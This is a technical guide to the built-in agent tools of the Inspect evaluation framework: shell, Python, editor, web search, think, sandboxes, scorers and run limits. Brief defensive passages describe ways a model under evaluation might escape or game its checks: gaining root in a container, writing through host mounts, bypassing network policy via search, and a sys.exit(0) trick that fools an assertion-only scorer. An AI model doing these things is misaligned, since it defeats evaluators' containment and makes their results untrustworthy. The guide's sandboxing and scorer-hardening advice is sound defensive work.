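# Inspect's built-in agent tools: bash, Python, text editor, web search and think

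## What the tools are and how a tool call runs

Inspect is an open-source Python framework for evaluating large language models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released it in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs. Evaluators use it to give a model a set of problems, record what the model does and score the results. Some problems need only a written answer, but others require the model to act, for example by finding a string hidden on a Linux machine or repairing a program. Inspect has built-in tools for these problems, including a shell, a Python interpreter, a text editor, web search and a tool for writing down thoughts between actions.

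### Tasks, samples and tools

An evaluation in Inspect is a *task*, which UK AISI's *Inspect* breaks down into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of *samples*. Each sample is one problem, with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for marking). The solver produces an answer, either through a single call to the model or through an agent, a program that lets the model act over many turns. The *scorer* then marks the sample. A small but complete task, leaving out the import lines, looks like this:

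```python
@task
def last_city():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="Which city is on the last line of cities.txt?",
            target="Lima",
            files={"cities.txt": "Oslo\nHanoi\nLima\n"},
        )],
        solver=react(tools=[bash(timeout=60)]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
    )
```

Inspect's built-in `react()` agent calls the model, runs the tools the model requests, and repeats this until the model submits an answer. The `includes()` scorer passes the sample if "Lima" appears anywhere in that answer. The last line selects Docker, a program that runs software in *containers*, which are Linux environments with their own file system, separate from the rest of the machine.

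A *tool* is a Python function that Inspect describes to the model and runs at the model's request. These five cover most of what an agent does with text, code and files:

| Tool | What the model can do with it | Where the work happens | In Inspect since |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bash()` | Run a shell command | Sandbox | 2024 |
| `python()` | Run Python code | Sandbox | 2024 |
| `text_editor()` | View, create and edit text files | Sandbox | March 2025 |
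| `web_search()` | Search the web | Model developer's API or a separate search service | 2024 |
| `think()` | Write down a thought | Nowhere outside the conversation | March 2025 |

UK AISI's *Standard Tools* also documents a shell that keeps its state between calls (`bash_session()`), a graphical desktop, code execution on the model developer's servers, three read-only file tools, packaged skills, a to-do list, a memory directory, and tools for contacting a human operator.

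The dates come from UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), which begins with version 0.3.2 on 21 April 2024, shortly before the announced release. Version 0.3.15 added sandboxes on 15 June 2024. The shell, Python and search tools already existed by 2 August 2024, when version 0.3.19 moved them from the solver module to the tool module, where they still are. Version 0.3.76 added `text_editor()` and `bash_session()` on 23 March 2025, and version 0.3.77 added `think()` two days later.

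### One bash call, step by step

In the task above, the model has to read the last line of a file that isn't in its context, so it will probably use the shell.

1. Inspect sends the model the question along with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose, and the type and meaning of every argument. The model replies with a structured request that names `bash` and gives `tail -n 1 cities.txt` as the command.
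2. Inspect checks the arguments against the tool's declared types and calls the matching Python function. This function runs in the evaluation process, the ordinary Python program that the evaluator started.
3. The function calls `sandbox().exec()`, which passes the command to the container belonging to this sample.
4. The command runs in the container. `exec()` hands back its output, its error output and a flag for whether it succeeded.
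5. The tool function turns this into text, here the word "Lima". Inspect appends the text to the conversation as a message and calls the model again.

UK AISI's *Tool Basics* explains that the model only generates a request to call a tool, and Inspect makes the call. The example loop in UK AISI's *Custom Agents* generates a reply, executes any tool calls in it, adds the results to the message history, and repeats until a reply contains no tool calls. Inspect also keeps a transcript of each sample with every model call and tool call in order, so an evaluator can later check which commands produced an answer.

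Steps 2 and 3 happen in different places. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the code of tools, agents and scorers always runs as part of the evaluation, and only the work it requests through `sandbox()` runs in the container. The built-in shell, Python and editor tools all make such requests, but a tool that an evaluator writes may not. If it opens a file with Python's own `open()`, it reads from the evaluator's disk, whatever the task's sandbox setting.

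UK AISI calls this separation a distinguishing feature of Inspect. The institute has also helped other evaluators adopt its sandboxing software, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research.

### Setting up the sandbox

Every sample gets its own sandbox, even when the evaluator defines the sandbox once for the whole task, so a file that the model deletes in one sample is still there in the next. Inspect does the slow work, such as building or downloading images, once before the samples begin. It then creates a sandbox when each sample starts and removes it when the sample ends. To see what the model left behind, an evaluator can turn off the removal with `--no-sandbox-cleanup` and open a shell in the finished container. By default, the Docker provider runs at most twice as many sandboxes at a time as the machine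 running the evaluation has processors.

The container's contents depend on the files next to the task. With no configuration, Inspect starts the official `python:3.12-bookworm` image, a Debian Linux system with Python 3.12. If there is a Dockerfile, a recipe for building an image, Inspect builds that image. If there is a Compose file, which lists one or more containers with their settings, Inspect creates what the file describes. The publisher of the default image can release an updated version under the same name at any time, so two runs of the same task some months apart may use different software. Evaluators who need the same environment each time can fix the image by its digest, a hash of its exact contents.

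Individual samples can also copy files into the sandbox through the `files` field, which takes either the files' contents or a path to them. The `setup` field holds a bash script that Inspect runs in the sandbox once the files are in place. For a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle in which the model searches for a secret string, the files might be the puzzle's programs and the script might start a server.

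One sample can also have several containers. A Compose file might define a `default` container for the model to work in and a `victim` container for it to attack. Calling `sandbox()` without a name reaches the container named `default`. If there isn't one, it reaches the container marked `x-default`, or otherwise the first in the file. Calling `sandbox("victim")` reaches the `victim` container, and a file name such as `victim:flag.txt` in the sample's `files` field places a file there. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool* lists the name of a sandbox environment, a time limit and a user account as options for the shell and Python tools.

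Docker is one of several *sandbox providers*. Separate packages add providers for Kubernetes clusters, the cloud services Daytona and Modal, Amazon EC2 machines, virtual machines under Proxmox or Vagrant, and NVIDIA's OpenShell. Several accept the same Dockerfile and Compose files as Docker, so a task written for Docker can often move to a cluster with little change. Inspect also includes a `local` provider, which offers no isolation and runs commands directly in the file system of the evaluation. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts `local` to evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

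### Network access

When a task has no Compose file, Inspect generates one with the setting `network_mode: none`. Processes in the container then have no network connection, so the model cannot download a package or fetch a page from the shell. UK AISI made this the default in version 0.3.18, on 14 July 2024.

An evaluator who supplies a custom Compose file loses that protection unless the file restates it. Inspect replaces the generated file with the custom one rather than merging them, and Docker Compose gives containers outbound internet access by default. Adding a file only to raise a memory limit therefore also gives the model internet access, without an error message. Setting `network_mode: none` for every container in the custom file prevents this. Containers that must reach each other but not the internet can share an internal Docker network instead.

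The setting restricts only processes inside the container, not the evaluation process or the model developer's servers, so `web_search()` still works when the container is offline.

### Limits on output and file size

By default, Inspect limits command output to 10 MB and file reads to 100 MB to keep a runaway command from exhausting memory or stalling the evaluation. Environment variables can raise both limits. Reading a file over the limit raises an error. When a command's output is over the limit, `exec()` keeps only the end and reports success, at least with the providers built into Inspect. The end is usually the useful part of a compiler log, but a JSON document without its beginning no longer parses. UK AISI advises anyone who needs large output in full to have the command write to a file and then read the file.

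The June 2026 version of UK AISI's *Custom Tools* listed an error for command output over the limit. The November 2026 pages on sandboxes instead describe output being truncated without an error, so code written today should not rely on an exception.

A separate, smaller cap applies to the output the model receives. Inspect shortens a tool's result to the size set by `max_tool_output`, or by the tool's own `max_output` value, before adding it to the conversation. A command's output can therefore be far below 10 MB and still reach the model incomplete. A scorer that calls `exec()` itself can receive more of the output than the model did, because only the 10 MB limit applies to that call.

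### Errors the model sees and errors that end the sample

When a command fails, `bash()` returns the error message to the model as ordinary text, and Inspect does not treat the failure as an error. If the model had mistyped the file name, for example, it would have received `tail`'s message that no such file exists.

Inspect reports *expected* tool errors to the model, which can then try something else. These include a command that runs past its time limit, missing permission to read or write a file, binary data where the tool expected text, a file over the size limit, and any `ToolError`, an exception that a tool's author raises to send the model a message. *Unexpected* errors, such as a lost connection to a remote container, stop the sample and leave it in an error state instead of reaching the model. Before version 0.3.16 (June 2024), Inspect passed any exception in a tool to the model.

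Expected and unexpected errors affect scores differently. After an expected error, the model carries on and the scorer marks whatever it finally submits. A sample that stops on an unexpected error normally receives no mark and drops out of the average. Suppose that in a run of three samples, one answer is right, one is wrong, and the third sample fails because its container is lost. If the evaluator has set the run to continue after errors, the accuracy is 1/2. With the option `score_on_error`, Inspect also marks the partial work in the failed sample, and if that work is wrong, the accuracy becomes 1/3. Reports of results from an unreliable cluster should include the number of failed samples, because readers can't tell it from the accuracy alone.

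A timeout can belong to either group, because it can mean that the command was too slow or that the sandbox never replied. The current interface lets providers attach a reason. Docker reports `command` when the command itself ran too long and `no_response` when the wait for Docker expired. A scorer that runs the model's program against tests can count a `command` timeout as a wrong answer and a `no_response` timeout as an infrastructure fault. Some providers do not classify timeouts, so the scorer's author has to decide how to count them.

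When a sandbox does not respond in time, the provider may retry the command up to twice. Retrying `tail` is harmless, but a command that appends a line to a file might append it more than once. Tool authors can turn off retries for such commands with `timeout_retry=False`.

### How far to trust the container

Evaluators often have the model work under an account without administrator ("root") rights. This helps keep an honest agent away from files it should not touch, but UK AISI warns against relying on it to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may obtain root rights within its container. Containment has to come from the container software and the machine it runs on. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs (version 24.0.6 or later), but it does not check for security updates, so evaluators have to do that themselves.

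A *mount* makes a directory of the host machine visible inside a container. If the model can write to that directory, it can change files outside its sandbox, including files that affect later samples. Since version 0.3.280 (14 October 2026), Inspect has blocked writable host mounts in Docker sandboxes by default. Evaluators can still share a directory read-only, copy data in through the sample's `files` field, or use a storage volume that Docker manages. Tasks that relied on a writable mount now need one of these alternatives or an explicit opt-in whose name begins with `unsafe`. The check covers only mounts, so a Compose file that gives a container special privileges or access to host devices can still expose the host.

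Two weeks later, version 0.3.286 tightened how Inspect's `read_file()` method reads files from Docker containers. The method previously used elevated rights and now uses the container's default account, which is root in many images. Code that collects a file on the agent's behalf, as a scorer often does, should therefore specify the account that the agent's tools run under, because Inspect does not infer it from the tool settings.

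## Running commands and editing files

Most of the calls a model makes in a sandbox run commands or change files. Inspect provides `bash()`, `python()`, `bash_session()` and `text_editor()` for this. The evaluator sets each tool's options when writing the task, and the model can set only the arguments of each call.

| Tool | Arguments from the model | Options for the evaluator | What comes back | Default time limit |
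|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bash()` | `cmd`, a shell command | `timeout`, `user`, `sandbox`, `background` | Output and error messages | None |
| `python()` | `code`, a Python script | `timeout`, `user`, `sandbox` | Printed output and error messages | None |
| `bash_session()` | Text to type into the shell, or a request to restart it | `timeout`, `wait_for_output`, `user`, `instance` | Output so far, possibly empty | 35 seconds per call |
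| `text_editor()` | An editing command, a path and that command's own fields | `timeout`, `user` | File contents, a confirmation or an error message | 180 seconds |

UK AISI's API reference of June 2026 lists all of these options except `background`, which appears in the newer documentation of November.

The tools run under the sandbox's default account unless the evaluator specifies another with `user`. It is usually best to run them all under the same account, because if the editor ran as root and the shell as an ordinary user, the model could create a file with the editor and then be unable to change it from the shell.

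In a task with several containers, the `sandbox` option selects one by name. The June reference has no such option for `bash_session()` or `text_editor()`.

### Each bash() call starts a new shell

A `bash()` call runs a command in a new shell and returns its text output. Without a time limit, a command that never finishes, such as a web server started in the foreground, can hold up the sample indefinitely. UK AISI therefore sets a limit of 180 seconds in its examples. UK AISI's *SWE-bench* gives a default of 210 seconds for the shell, Python and editor tools in Inspect's version of the SWE-bench benchmark, in which the model repairs a code base from a description of the problem. After a timeout, the model sees an error and can carry on, and any files the command had already written stay on disk.

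The new shell matters as soon as one command depends on an earlier one. Suppose that the sandbox's starting directory is `/work`, and that the model's first call changes directory and sets a variable:

```bash
cd /tmp
export CITY=Lima
```

Its second call prints both:

```bash
pwd
echo "CITY=$CITY"
```

The two shell tools give different results for the second call:

| Tool | Directory printed | Variable printed |
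|---|---|---|
| `bash()` | `/work` | `CITY=` |
| `bash_session()` | `/tmp` | `CITY=Lima` |

With `bash()`, the first shell closed when its call ended, so the directory change and the variable were lost. Neither call failed, so the model received no error message. If it continues as though it were still in `/tmp`, it may write its next file to the wrong place.

The simplest remedy is to put dependent commands in one call, as in `cd /tmp && pwd`. The model can also save settings to a file, because the container's file system lasts for the whole sample. If the first call runs `echo 'export CITY=Lima' > /tmp/settings.sh`, any later call can begin with `. /tmp/settings.sh` to load the variable.

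### Leaving a command running

Processes can outlive a `bash()` call too, provided that the model detaches them from the shell that started them. This lets a model run a job that takes longer than the time limit:

```bash
nohup python3 train.py > /tmp/task.log 2>&1 &
echo $!
```

The final `&` on the first line starts the program without waiting for it to finish, and `nohup` keeps it running when the shell closes. The middle of the line sends the program's output and error messages to a file, which is the only way to read them in a later call. The second line prints the process number. If that number is 4312, the model can later run `ps -p 4312` to check whether the program is still running, `tail /tmp/task.log` to read its latest output, or `kill 4312` to stop it.

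The `bash` option encourages this way of working. According to UK AISI, it only adds guidance to the tool's description and does not change how commands run. If the model runs a slow command in the foreground, the command still times out. A model can also use the same technique without the option. Because the option changes the text the model reads, evaluators should keep it the same across runs they want to compare.

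Checking on a job also uses up messages. UK AISI's sample capture-the-flag task allows 30, and each check adds two, one for the model's request and one for the tool's result. A model can check less often by putting `sleep 60` before `tail`, as long as the pause fits within the tool's time limit.

### A shell that stays open

`bash_session()` keeps one shell process alive between calls, along with its working directory, its variables and any program running in it. According to the PyPI page for *inspect-tool-support*, a package of Inspect code that runs inside the sandbox, each tool call starts a short-lived process in the container. If the tool needs to keep state, as `bash_session()` does, this process passes the request to a long-running server in the same container, which does the work and returns the result.

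The model types into the session much as a person types into a terminal. It can send a command followed by a newline, or input that a running program is waiting for, such as a password. `bash_session()` is the better choice for programs that the model needs to answer or interrupt while they run, because `bash()` cannot send more text to a command that has already started.

After sending the text, the tool waits for output, for up to 30 seconds by default. If nothing arrives in that time, it returns an empty string, and the program carries on. Take a build that prints nothing for 40 seconds and then reports success:

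1. The model sends `make` and a newline. After 30 seconds the call returns an empty string.
2. The model calls the tool again to collect more output. About 10 seconds later the build finishes, and the call returns its message.

A command may still be running when the tool returns an empty result. Output can also arrive in pieces, and UK AISI notes that the model may need several calls to collect it all. If the model sends its next command too soon, the text may go to the running program instead of the shell.

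`wait_for_output` sets how long a call waits for the program to print something. `timeout` limits the whole call and defaults to five seconds longer than `wait_for_output`. UK AISI's examples set `timeout=180` but leave `wait_for_output` at 30 seconds, so a build that prints nothing in that time still produces an empty string. Programs with longer silences need a higher `wait_for_output`.

The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool* prints a unique marker line after every command and reads output until that line appears, so the model always learns when a command has finished. If a command waits for input, the marker never appears, so the code needs a deadline after which it kills the shell and starts another. For this reason, Anthropic's tool does not support password prompts or full-screen editors. Inspect's session can handle a password prompt, but the model has to work out whether a command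 is done.

If the shell gets stuck, the model can restart it. The new shell would not have the directory change or the `CITY` variable from the earlier example, but files would remain on disk.

The `instance` option controls which tools share a shell. Each distinct value has its own shell process, so an evaluator can keep two agents in one sample in separate working directories by giving their sessions different `instance` values. Since version 0.3.282 (19 October 2026), Inspect also has *tool state scopes* for agents that run at the same time. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, `bash_session()` uses the scope as its instance when the evaluator has not set one. Separate shells still share one file system, so one agent can overwrite another's files.

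### Python in the sandbox

`python()` runs the model's code as a script, and the model sees only what the script prints. People used to notebooks may expect the value of the last line to appear by itself. In a script it does not:

```python
total = 435678 + 23457
total
```

This code runs without error and returns no text. With `print(total)` as the last line, the code returns 459135. If the script raises an exception, the model receives the error message Python prints.

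Each call starts a new Python process, so `total` and any imported modules are gone in the next one. As with `bash()`, the model has to use files to carry data forward. For example, one script can save a table as a CSV file for the next to load. If a task needs to keep Python variables in memory, the evaluator can provide `bash_session()`, where the model can start the interactive Python interpreter and leave it open.

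`python()` requires Python to be installed in the sandbox. Inspect's default image includes it, but a custom image may not. If Python is installed, a model with `bash()` can also run it from the shell, so `python()` is largely a convenience. Its main benefit is that the model can send a script without escaping quotation marks and dollar signs for the shell.

### Python on the model developer's servers

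`code_execution()` looks similar to `python()`, but normally runs the code on the model provider's servers. UK AISI says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok models support this. The server-side environment does not keep files or anything else between executions. It also has no access to the sample's container, so a script there could not open the `cities.txt` file from the first example. UK AISI recommends the tool more for individual problems, such as a calculation, than for long tasks in which each step builds on the last.

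For a model without server-side execution, Inspect falls back to `python()`, which requires a sandbox. Scripts run with `python()` can read the sample's files and leave new ones behind, but scripts run server-side cannot, so two models may run the same task under different conditions. To compare them, an evaluator can use `python()` for both, or turn off server-side execution for OpenAI models with `code_execution(providers={"openai": False})`. Setting `providers={"python": False}` removes the fallback.

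Some companies charge separately for server-side execution. Gemini 2.x models cannot combine it with other function tools, and Inspect raises an error if a task uses both. Gemini 3 models do not have this restriction.

### Viewing and editing files

`text_editor()` performs several operations through one tool. The model names an operation in the `command` field and a file in the `path` field, then adds whatever else the operation needs. UK AISI based this format on Anthropic's editor tool. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* defines the first four operations below, and the fifth comes from an earlier version of the format:

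| Command | Further fields | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `view` | `view_range` (optional) | Shows a file or lists a directory |
| `create` | `file_text` | Creates a file with the given text |
| `str_replace` | `old_str`, `new_str` | Replaces one passage with another |
| `insert` | `insert_line`, `insert_text` | Adds text after the given line |
| `undo_edit` | None | Reverses the last edit to the file |

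Line numbers start at 1. A `view_range` of `[20, 40]` shows lines 20 to 40, and `[20, -1]` shows line 20 to the end. Setting `insert_line` to 0 puts the new text at the top of the file. Listing a directory requires the `find` program in one of the sandbox's standard program directories, so it can fail in a very small image even when viewing files works.

Most changes to existing code go through `str_replace`. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and it must occur only once. Suppose that the model has to repair this file, `shapes.py`, in which `area` should multiply its two inputs:

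```python
def area(w, h):
    result = w + h
    return result

def perimeter(w, h):
    result = w + h
    return 2 * result
```

The model asks to replace `result = w + h` with `result = w * h`. The old text occurs twice, so the edit fails and the file stays as it was. Anthropic's sample error for this case gives the number of matches and adds: "Please provide more context to make a unique match." The model then tries again with a longer passage that includes the line above:

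```python
def area(w, h):
    result = w + h
```

This passage occurs only once, so the second edit succeeds and leaves `perimeter` unchanged. The edit would also have failed if the old text had not been in the file, perhaps because the model got the indentation wrong. The model could then have viewed the file again and copied the text correctly.

Anthropic's text editor had five commands, including `undo_edit`, when Anthropic published it as a separate tool in March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *13th March 2025*). Inspect added `text_editor()` ten days later. Anthropic then dropped `undo_edit` from the April 2025 version for Claude 4 and has not restored it. Inspect still kept an undo history in October 2026, when UK AISI changed how the tool stores it. A model without the command can reverse an edit by swapping the old and new text, or restore the file from version control if the project uses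 it.

### Native binding on Claude

`text_editor()` works with any model that can call tools. Inspect sends most models its own description of the editor, but for Claude it substitutes Anthropic's definition. This substitution is called *native binding*. Anthropic's definition contains little more than a name and a version because, as Anthropic explains, the format is built into the model and developers cannot modify it.

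Native binding changes how Claude requests an edit, but Inspect still makes the edit in the sample's sandbox. By contrast, the developer's version of `code_execution()` runs code on the developer's servers.

Binding can also give models different tools within the same evaluation. Anthropic's current definition, which applies to Claude 4 and later, has no undo command, while a model that receives Inspect's own definition may have one. This probably has little effect on scores, since a model can reverse an edit with another replacement, but undo requests that appear in only some models' transcripts don't indicate a difference in ability.

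UK AISI documents native binding for the editor but not for `bash()`. Claude also has a built-in format for a shell tool named `bash`. Anthropic's version keeps the session open between calls, so a change of directory carries over to the next call, but in Inspect's `bash()` it does not. If a Claude model runs `cd` in a call by itself and then fails to find a file in the next call, this mismatch is one possible cause, and `bash_session()` is worth trying.

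### Editor or shell?

A model with a shell can already edit files, so the editor adds no access that `bash()` lacks. Its advantage is that it makes some mistakes less likely. In the `shapes.py` example, a model might have used the shell's `sed` program:

```bash
sed -i 's/w + h/w * h/' shapes.py
```

This command changes both functions, which repairs `area` but breaks `perimeter`. It reports no error, so the model may not detect the mistake until a test fails. The text editor requires the old text to be unique, so it would reject the same edit and return an error message that the model can use to correct it.

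The editor also lets the model change one line without rewriting the whole file, which saves output and avoids accidental changes elsewhere. The model doesn't have to escape quotation marks and backslashes for the shell, because the code doesn't pass through a shell command. Evaluators can review an edit more easily than a `sed` expression, because the transcript shows the old text beside the new.

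The shell is better for changes that follow a pattern. Renaming a function in 40 files takes at least 40 calls to the editor but can take a single shell command. The editor's definition also adds 974 input tokens to each request for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 745 for earlier ones. Over 100 model calls, the larger figure adds up to 97,400 tokens, before any discount for caching. That is hard to justify in a task where the model only runs programs and reads their output. Providing both tools is a sensible default when the model has to repair existing code, and UK AISI's examples pair the editor with `bash_session()`.

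For tasks in which the model should read files but not change them, UK AISI provides `read_file()`, `list_files()` and `grep()`, which searches files for a pattern. These limit the model to reading only if the task leaves out the text editor, `python()` and shell tools such as `bash()`, since the model can write to files with any of them. `read_file()` counts its starting line from 0, whereas the editor counts from 1, which can cause confusion when comparing transcripts.

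## Web search, think, and combining the tools in a task

`web_search()` and `think()` need no sandbox, and evaluators can add either to an agent that already has a shell and an editor.

### How web_search() chooses a provider

Inspect sends each search to a *search provider*. Internal providers are the search functions built into the model APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI (Grok), Mistral and Perplexity. Each works only with that company's models and needs no extra API key. External providers, such as Tavily, Exa and Google's Programmable Search Engine, are separate services that work with any model but require an account. Google's Programmable Search Engine is called `google` in the settings, while the search built into Gemini models is called `gemini`.

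UK AISI gives these rules for choosing between them:

- `web_search()` without arguments enables every internal provider, so each model uses its own developer's search.
- Naming an external provider turns that default off. The evaluator then has to name any internal providers that should stay available.
- If an enabled internal provider matches the model, Inspect uses it ahead of any external one.
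- If none matches, Inspect needs an external provider to fall back on.

With `web_search(["openai", "tavily"])` on a GPT-6 model, Inspect uses `openai` rather than `tavily` and includes OpenAI's search tool in its request. The search runs on OpenAI's servers during the model call, and the reply includes citations to the pages used. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads the results, so one call may cover several searches.

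On a Claude model, the same line uses Tavily. Claude calls `web_search` with a query, and Inspect's tool function sends that query to Tavily from the evaluation process. Inspect then adds the results to the conversation as a tool message and calls Claude again. Claude's built-in search stays disabled because the list doesn't include `anthropic`. With `web_search(["openai", "anthropic", "tavily"])`, both models would use their developers' search.

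### Why searches are hard to compare between models

The providers differ in what they return and in how an evaluator can restrict them:

| Provider | What the search produces | Domain filters |
|---|---|---|
| `openai` | An answer by the evaluated model, with citations | `filters` |
| `anthropic` | Search results inside the model's response | `allowed_domains`, `blocked_domains` |
| `tavily` | A set number of search results | `include_domains`, `exclude_domains` |
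| `exa` | An answer written by Exa's own model, with citations | None among Inspect's listed options |
| `google` | The contents of web pages that a model has judged relevant | None among Inspect's listed options |

With Exa, a second language model reads the pages and writes an answer before the evaluated model receives anything, so a good score may partly reflect Exa's model. With `google`, a model (by default the one under evaluation) checks whether each result is relevant. A weak model may therefore discard useful pages. These checks also add model calls to the bill, and most providers charge separately for searches.

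For Claude 4.6 and later, Inspect uses a newer version of Anthropic's search that filters results dynamically, except when the model runs on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex platform. Setting `type` to `web_search_20250305` in the `anthropic` options selects the earlier version for all Claude models.

Domain filters are useful when a benchmark's answers are online, for instance in a public code repository. Each provider has its own option names, so a filter has to be repeated for every provider in the list. The following setting blocks GitHub for models that use Tavily but not for OpenAI models:

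```python
web_search({
    "openai": True,
    "tavily": {"exclude_domains": ["github.com"]},
})
```

`web_search("tavily")` is usually better for comparing models because every model then searches through the same service with the same filters. Built-in search is better for testing how well a company's model and search work together. With either option, results can vary between runs because pages and rankings change.

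Providing the tool doesn't guarantee the model will use it. Perplexity's models, for example, decide whether to search unless the evaluator forces a tool call with `tool_choice`. Provider changes can also break a working task. In October 2026, UK AISI had to repair requests to Perplexity after the company moved its Sonar models to a new API.

### Searching while the container is offline

`web_search()` runs outside the container, so a model whose sandbox is offline can still find a package's documentation, but it can't install the package from the shell. It can also copy code from a search result into a file, so taking the container offline does not keep published solutions out of it. An evaluation that must run without web access must also leave out `web_search()`. Search queries leave the evaluator's machine, which could expose any confidential material in the task.

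UK AISI is stricter with outside agents such as Claude Code, which can run inside the sandbox and reach the model through Inspect. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, Inspect withholds built-in web search from these agents by default, because an agent could otherwise request it and get around the sandbox's network policy.

### What think() does

When a model calls `think()`, it records a thought as text. The call does nothing else and returns no new information, but the thought stays in the conversation, so the model can use it on later turns and the evaluator can read it in the transcript.

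`think()` differs from the reasoning built into many models, which Anthropic calls *extended thinking*. Built-in reasoning is part of generating a reply, and the developer's API controls it. `think()` is an ordinary tool call, so it also works with models that have no built-in reasoning. UK AISI says the tool is not a substitute for reasoning. Inspect's version follows an Anthropic article on the idea, but Anthropic now recommends extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases.

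UK AISI suggests using the think tool for three kinds of work. The first is analysing tool output before acting on it, particularly if the model may need to backtrack. The second is following detailed rules, such as checking a refund request against a company's policy. The third is making a sequence of decisions in which each step builds on the last and mistakes have serious consequences.

The evaluator can say when to use the tool by replacing its description:

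```python
think("Use this tool after a test fails to list possible causes "
      "before you change any code. It does not run anything.")
```

The same instructions can go in the system prompt instead, which UK AISI says can work better when they are long or complex. The effect varies between tasks and models, so evaluators should try both placements, then keep the wording fixed across the models they compare.

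### A complete code-repair task

The following task uses the faulty `shapes.py` from the editor example. Inspect copies the file into the sandbox, and the model has to repair it with the shell and the editor.

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.util import SandboxTimeoutError, sandbox
from inspect_ai.tool import bash, text_editor
from inspect_ai.solver import TaskState
from inspect_ai.agent import react
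from inspect_ai.scorer import (
    Score, scorer, Target, stderr, accuracy, INCORRECT, CORRECT
)
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample

SHAPES = """
def area(w, h):
    result = w + h
    return result

def perimeter(w, h):
    result = w + h
    return 2 * result
"""

@task
def repair():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="area() in shapes.py gives wrong results. Fix it.",
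            target="12 14",
            files={"shapes.py": SHAPES},
        )],
        solver=react(tools=[bash(timeout=60), text_editor(timeout=60)]),
        scorer=hidden_test(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=40,
        token_limit="200k",
        time_limit=15 * 60,
    )
```

The scorer goes in the same file. It adds a test to the sandbox after the model has finished, runs it, and compares the last line of output with the target:

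```python
TEST = """
from shapes import area, perimeter
print(area(3, 4), perimeter(3, 4))
"""

@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def hidden_test():
    async def score(state: TaskState, target: Target):
        await sandbox().write_file("check.py", TEST)
        try:
            result = await sandbox().exec(
                ["python", "check.py"], timeout=30
            )
        except SandboxTimeoutError as error:
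            if error.reason not in ("command", None):
                raise
            return Score(value=INCORRECT, explanation="Timed out")
        last_line = result.stdout.splitlines()[-1:]
        passed = result.success and last_line == [target.text]
        return Score(
            value=CORRECT if passed else INCORRECT,
            explanation=result.stdout + result.stderr,
        )
    return score
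```

A correct repair prints `12 14`. The unrepaired file prints `7 14`, and a careless replacement that changes both functions prints `12 24`, so neither passes.

The expected values stay in the evaluation process, outside the container. If the test asserted them and the scorer checked only whether the program succeeded, a `shapes.py` that called `sys.exit(0)` on import would pass, because Python would exit with a success code before reaching the assertions.

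### How the react() loop runs

`react()` is based on ReAct, a published method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* recommends it as the baseline for judging more complex agents, because hand-tuned designs often fail to beat it across varied tasks.

The agent starts with a system prompt that asks the model to reason before acting and to call a tool named `submit()` when it has an answer. Inspect adds `submit()` to the tool list by itself. A successful run of the repair task might go like this:

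1. The model runs `cat shapes.py` with `bash()` and sees both functions.
2. It changes the faulty line with `text_editor()`.
3. It runs `area(3, 4)` in the shell and gets 12.
4. It calls `submit()` with a short answer, such as "Fixed area()". The loop ends and the scorer runs.

The content of that answer does not affect the score here, because the scorer checks only the file. The `includes()` scorer, however, searches for the target in the model's output, and by default Inspect appends the submitted answer to any text the model wrote alongside the `submit()` call. A model that lists several candidates in that text and submits the wrong one could therefore still pass. Passing `submit=AgentSubmit(answer_only=True)` to `react()` gives the scorer only the submitted answer.

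Sometimes a model describes its next action without calling a tool. Inspect then sends it a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and includes an instruction to call `submit()` if it has finished. The evaluator can change this message or supply a function that decides whether to continue.

As with server-side code execution, Gemini 2.x cannot combine built-in search with function tools. `react()` adds a function tool, `submit()`, so `web_search("gemini")` probably fails with Gemini 2.x in a `react()` agent even if the task lists no other tools. Using an external search provider avoids the problem.

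### Allowing several attempts

The model normally has one attempt. With `attempts=3`, Inspect runs the task's main scorer after each submission. If the score is below 1.0, Inspect reports to the model that the answer was incorrect and lets it try again. This is similar to fixing a bug using feedback from tests, but the result measures success within three tries, so it isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

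The scorer in this example also leaves `check.py` in the container, so a model allowed several attempts can read the test before its second one. The file contains the inputs but not the expected results. A scorer for a multi-attempt task should still delete the file after each run, especially if knowing the inputs would make it easy to write code that handles only those cases.

### Setting limits on a run

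A model that never calls `submit()` would keep receiving the message to continue, so the task needs some other way to end. In UK AISI's *Agent Basics*, written for an earlier version of the agent, the institute advises evaluators always to set a limit. Inspect offers several:

| Setting | What it limits |
|---|---|
| `message_limit` | All messages in the conversation, including the prompt and tool results |
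| `turn_limit` | Calls to the model |
| `token_limit` | Tokens used across all calls, both input and output by default |
| `time_limit` | Clock time |
| `working_limit` | Clock time minus waiting, for example for a busy model API |
| `cost_limit` | Spending in dollars, if the evaluator has supplied prices |

The run described above takes eight messages before the submission: the system prompt, the question, and two for each of the three actions. A limit of 40 messages therefore leaves room for failed edits and further tests.

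A conversation reaches its token limit sooner than its length suggests, because every call sends the earlier messages to the model again. If the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each later call has 2,000 more than the one before, ten calls use 110,000 input tokens in total, although the last input is 20,000 tokens long. An evaluator can set `token_limit="output:200k"` to count only the tokens the model generates, including its reasoning.

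A sample can run out of time because the API was busy, so `working_limit` gives a fairer comparison than `time_limit`, which is still useful as a backstop. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* recommends using both because working time can leave out some work done during a wait.

A sample that reaches one of these limits ends without an error, and Inspect still scores it. UK AISI expects that such samples will nearly always be scored as incorrect. The repair task can be an exception, because a model that fixes the file but runs out of messages before submitting still passes.

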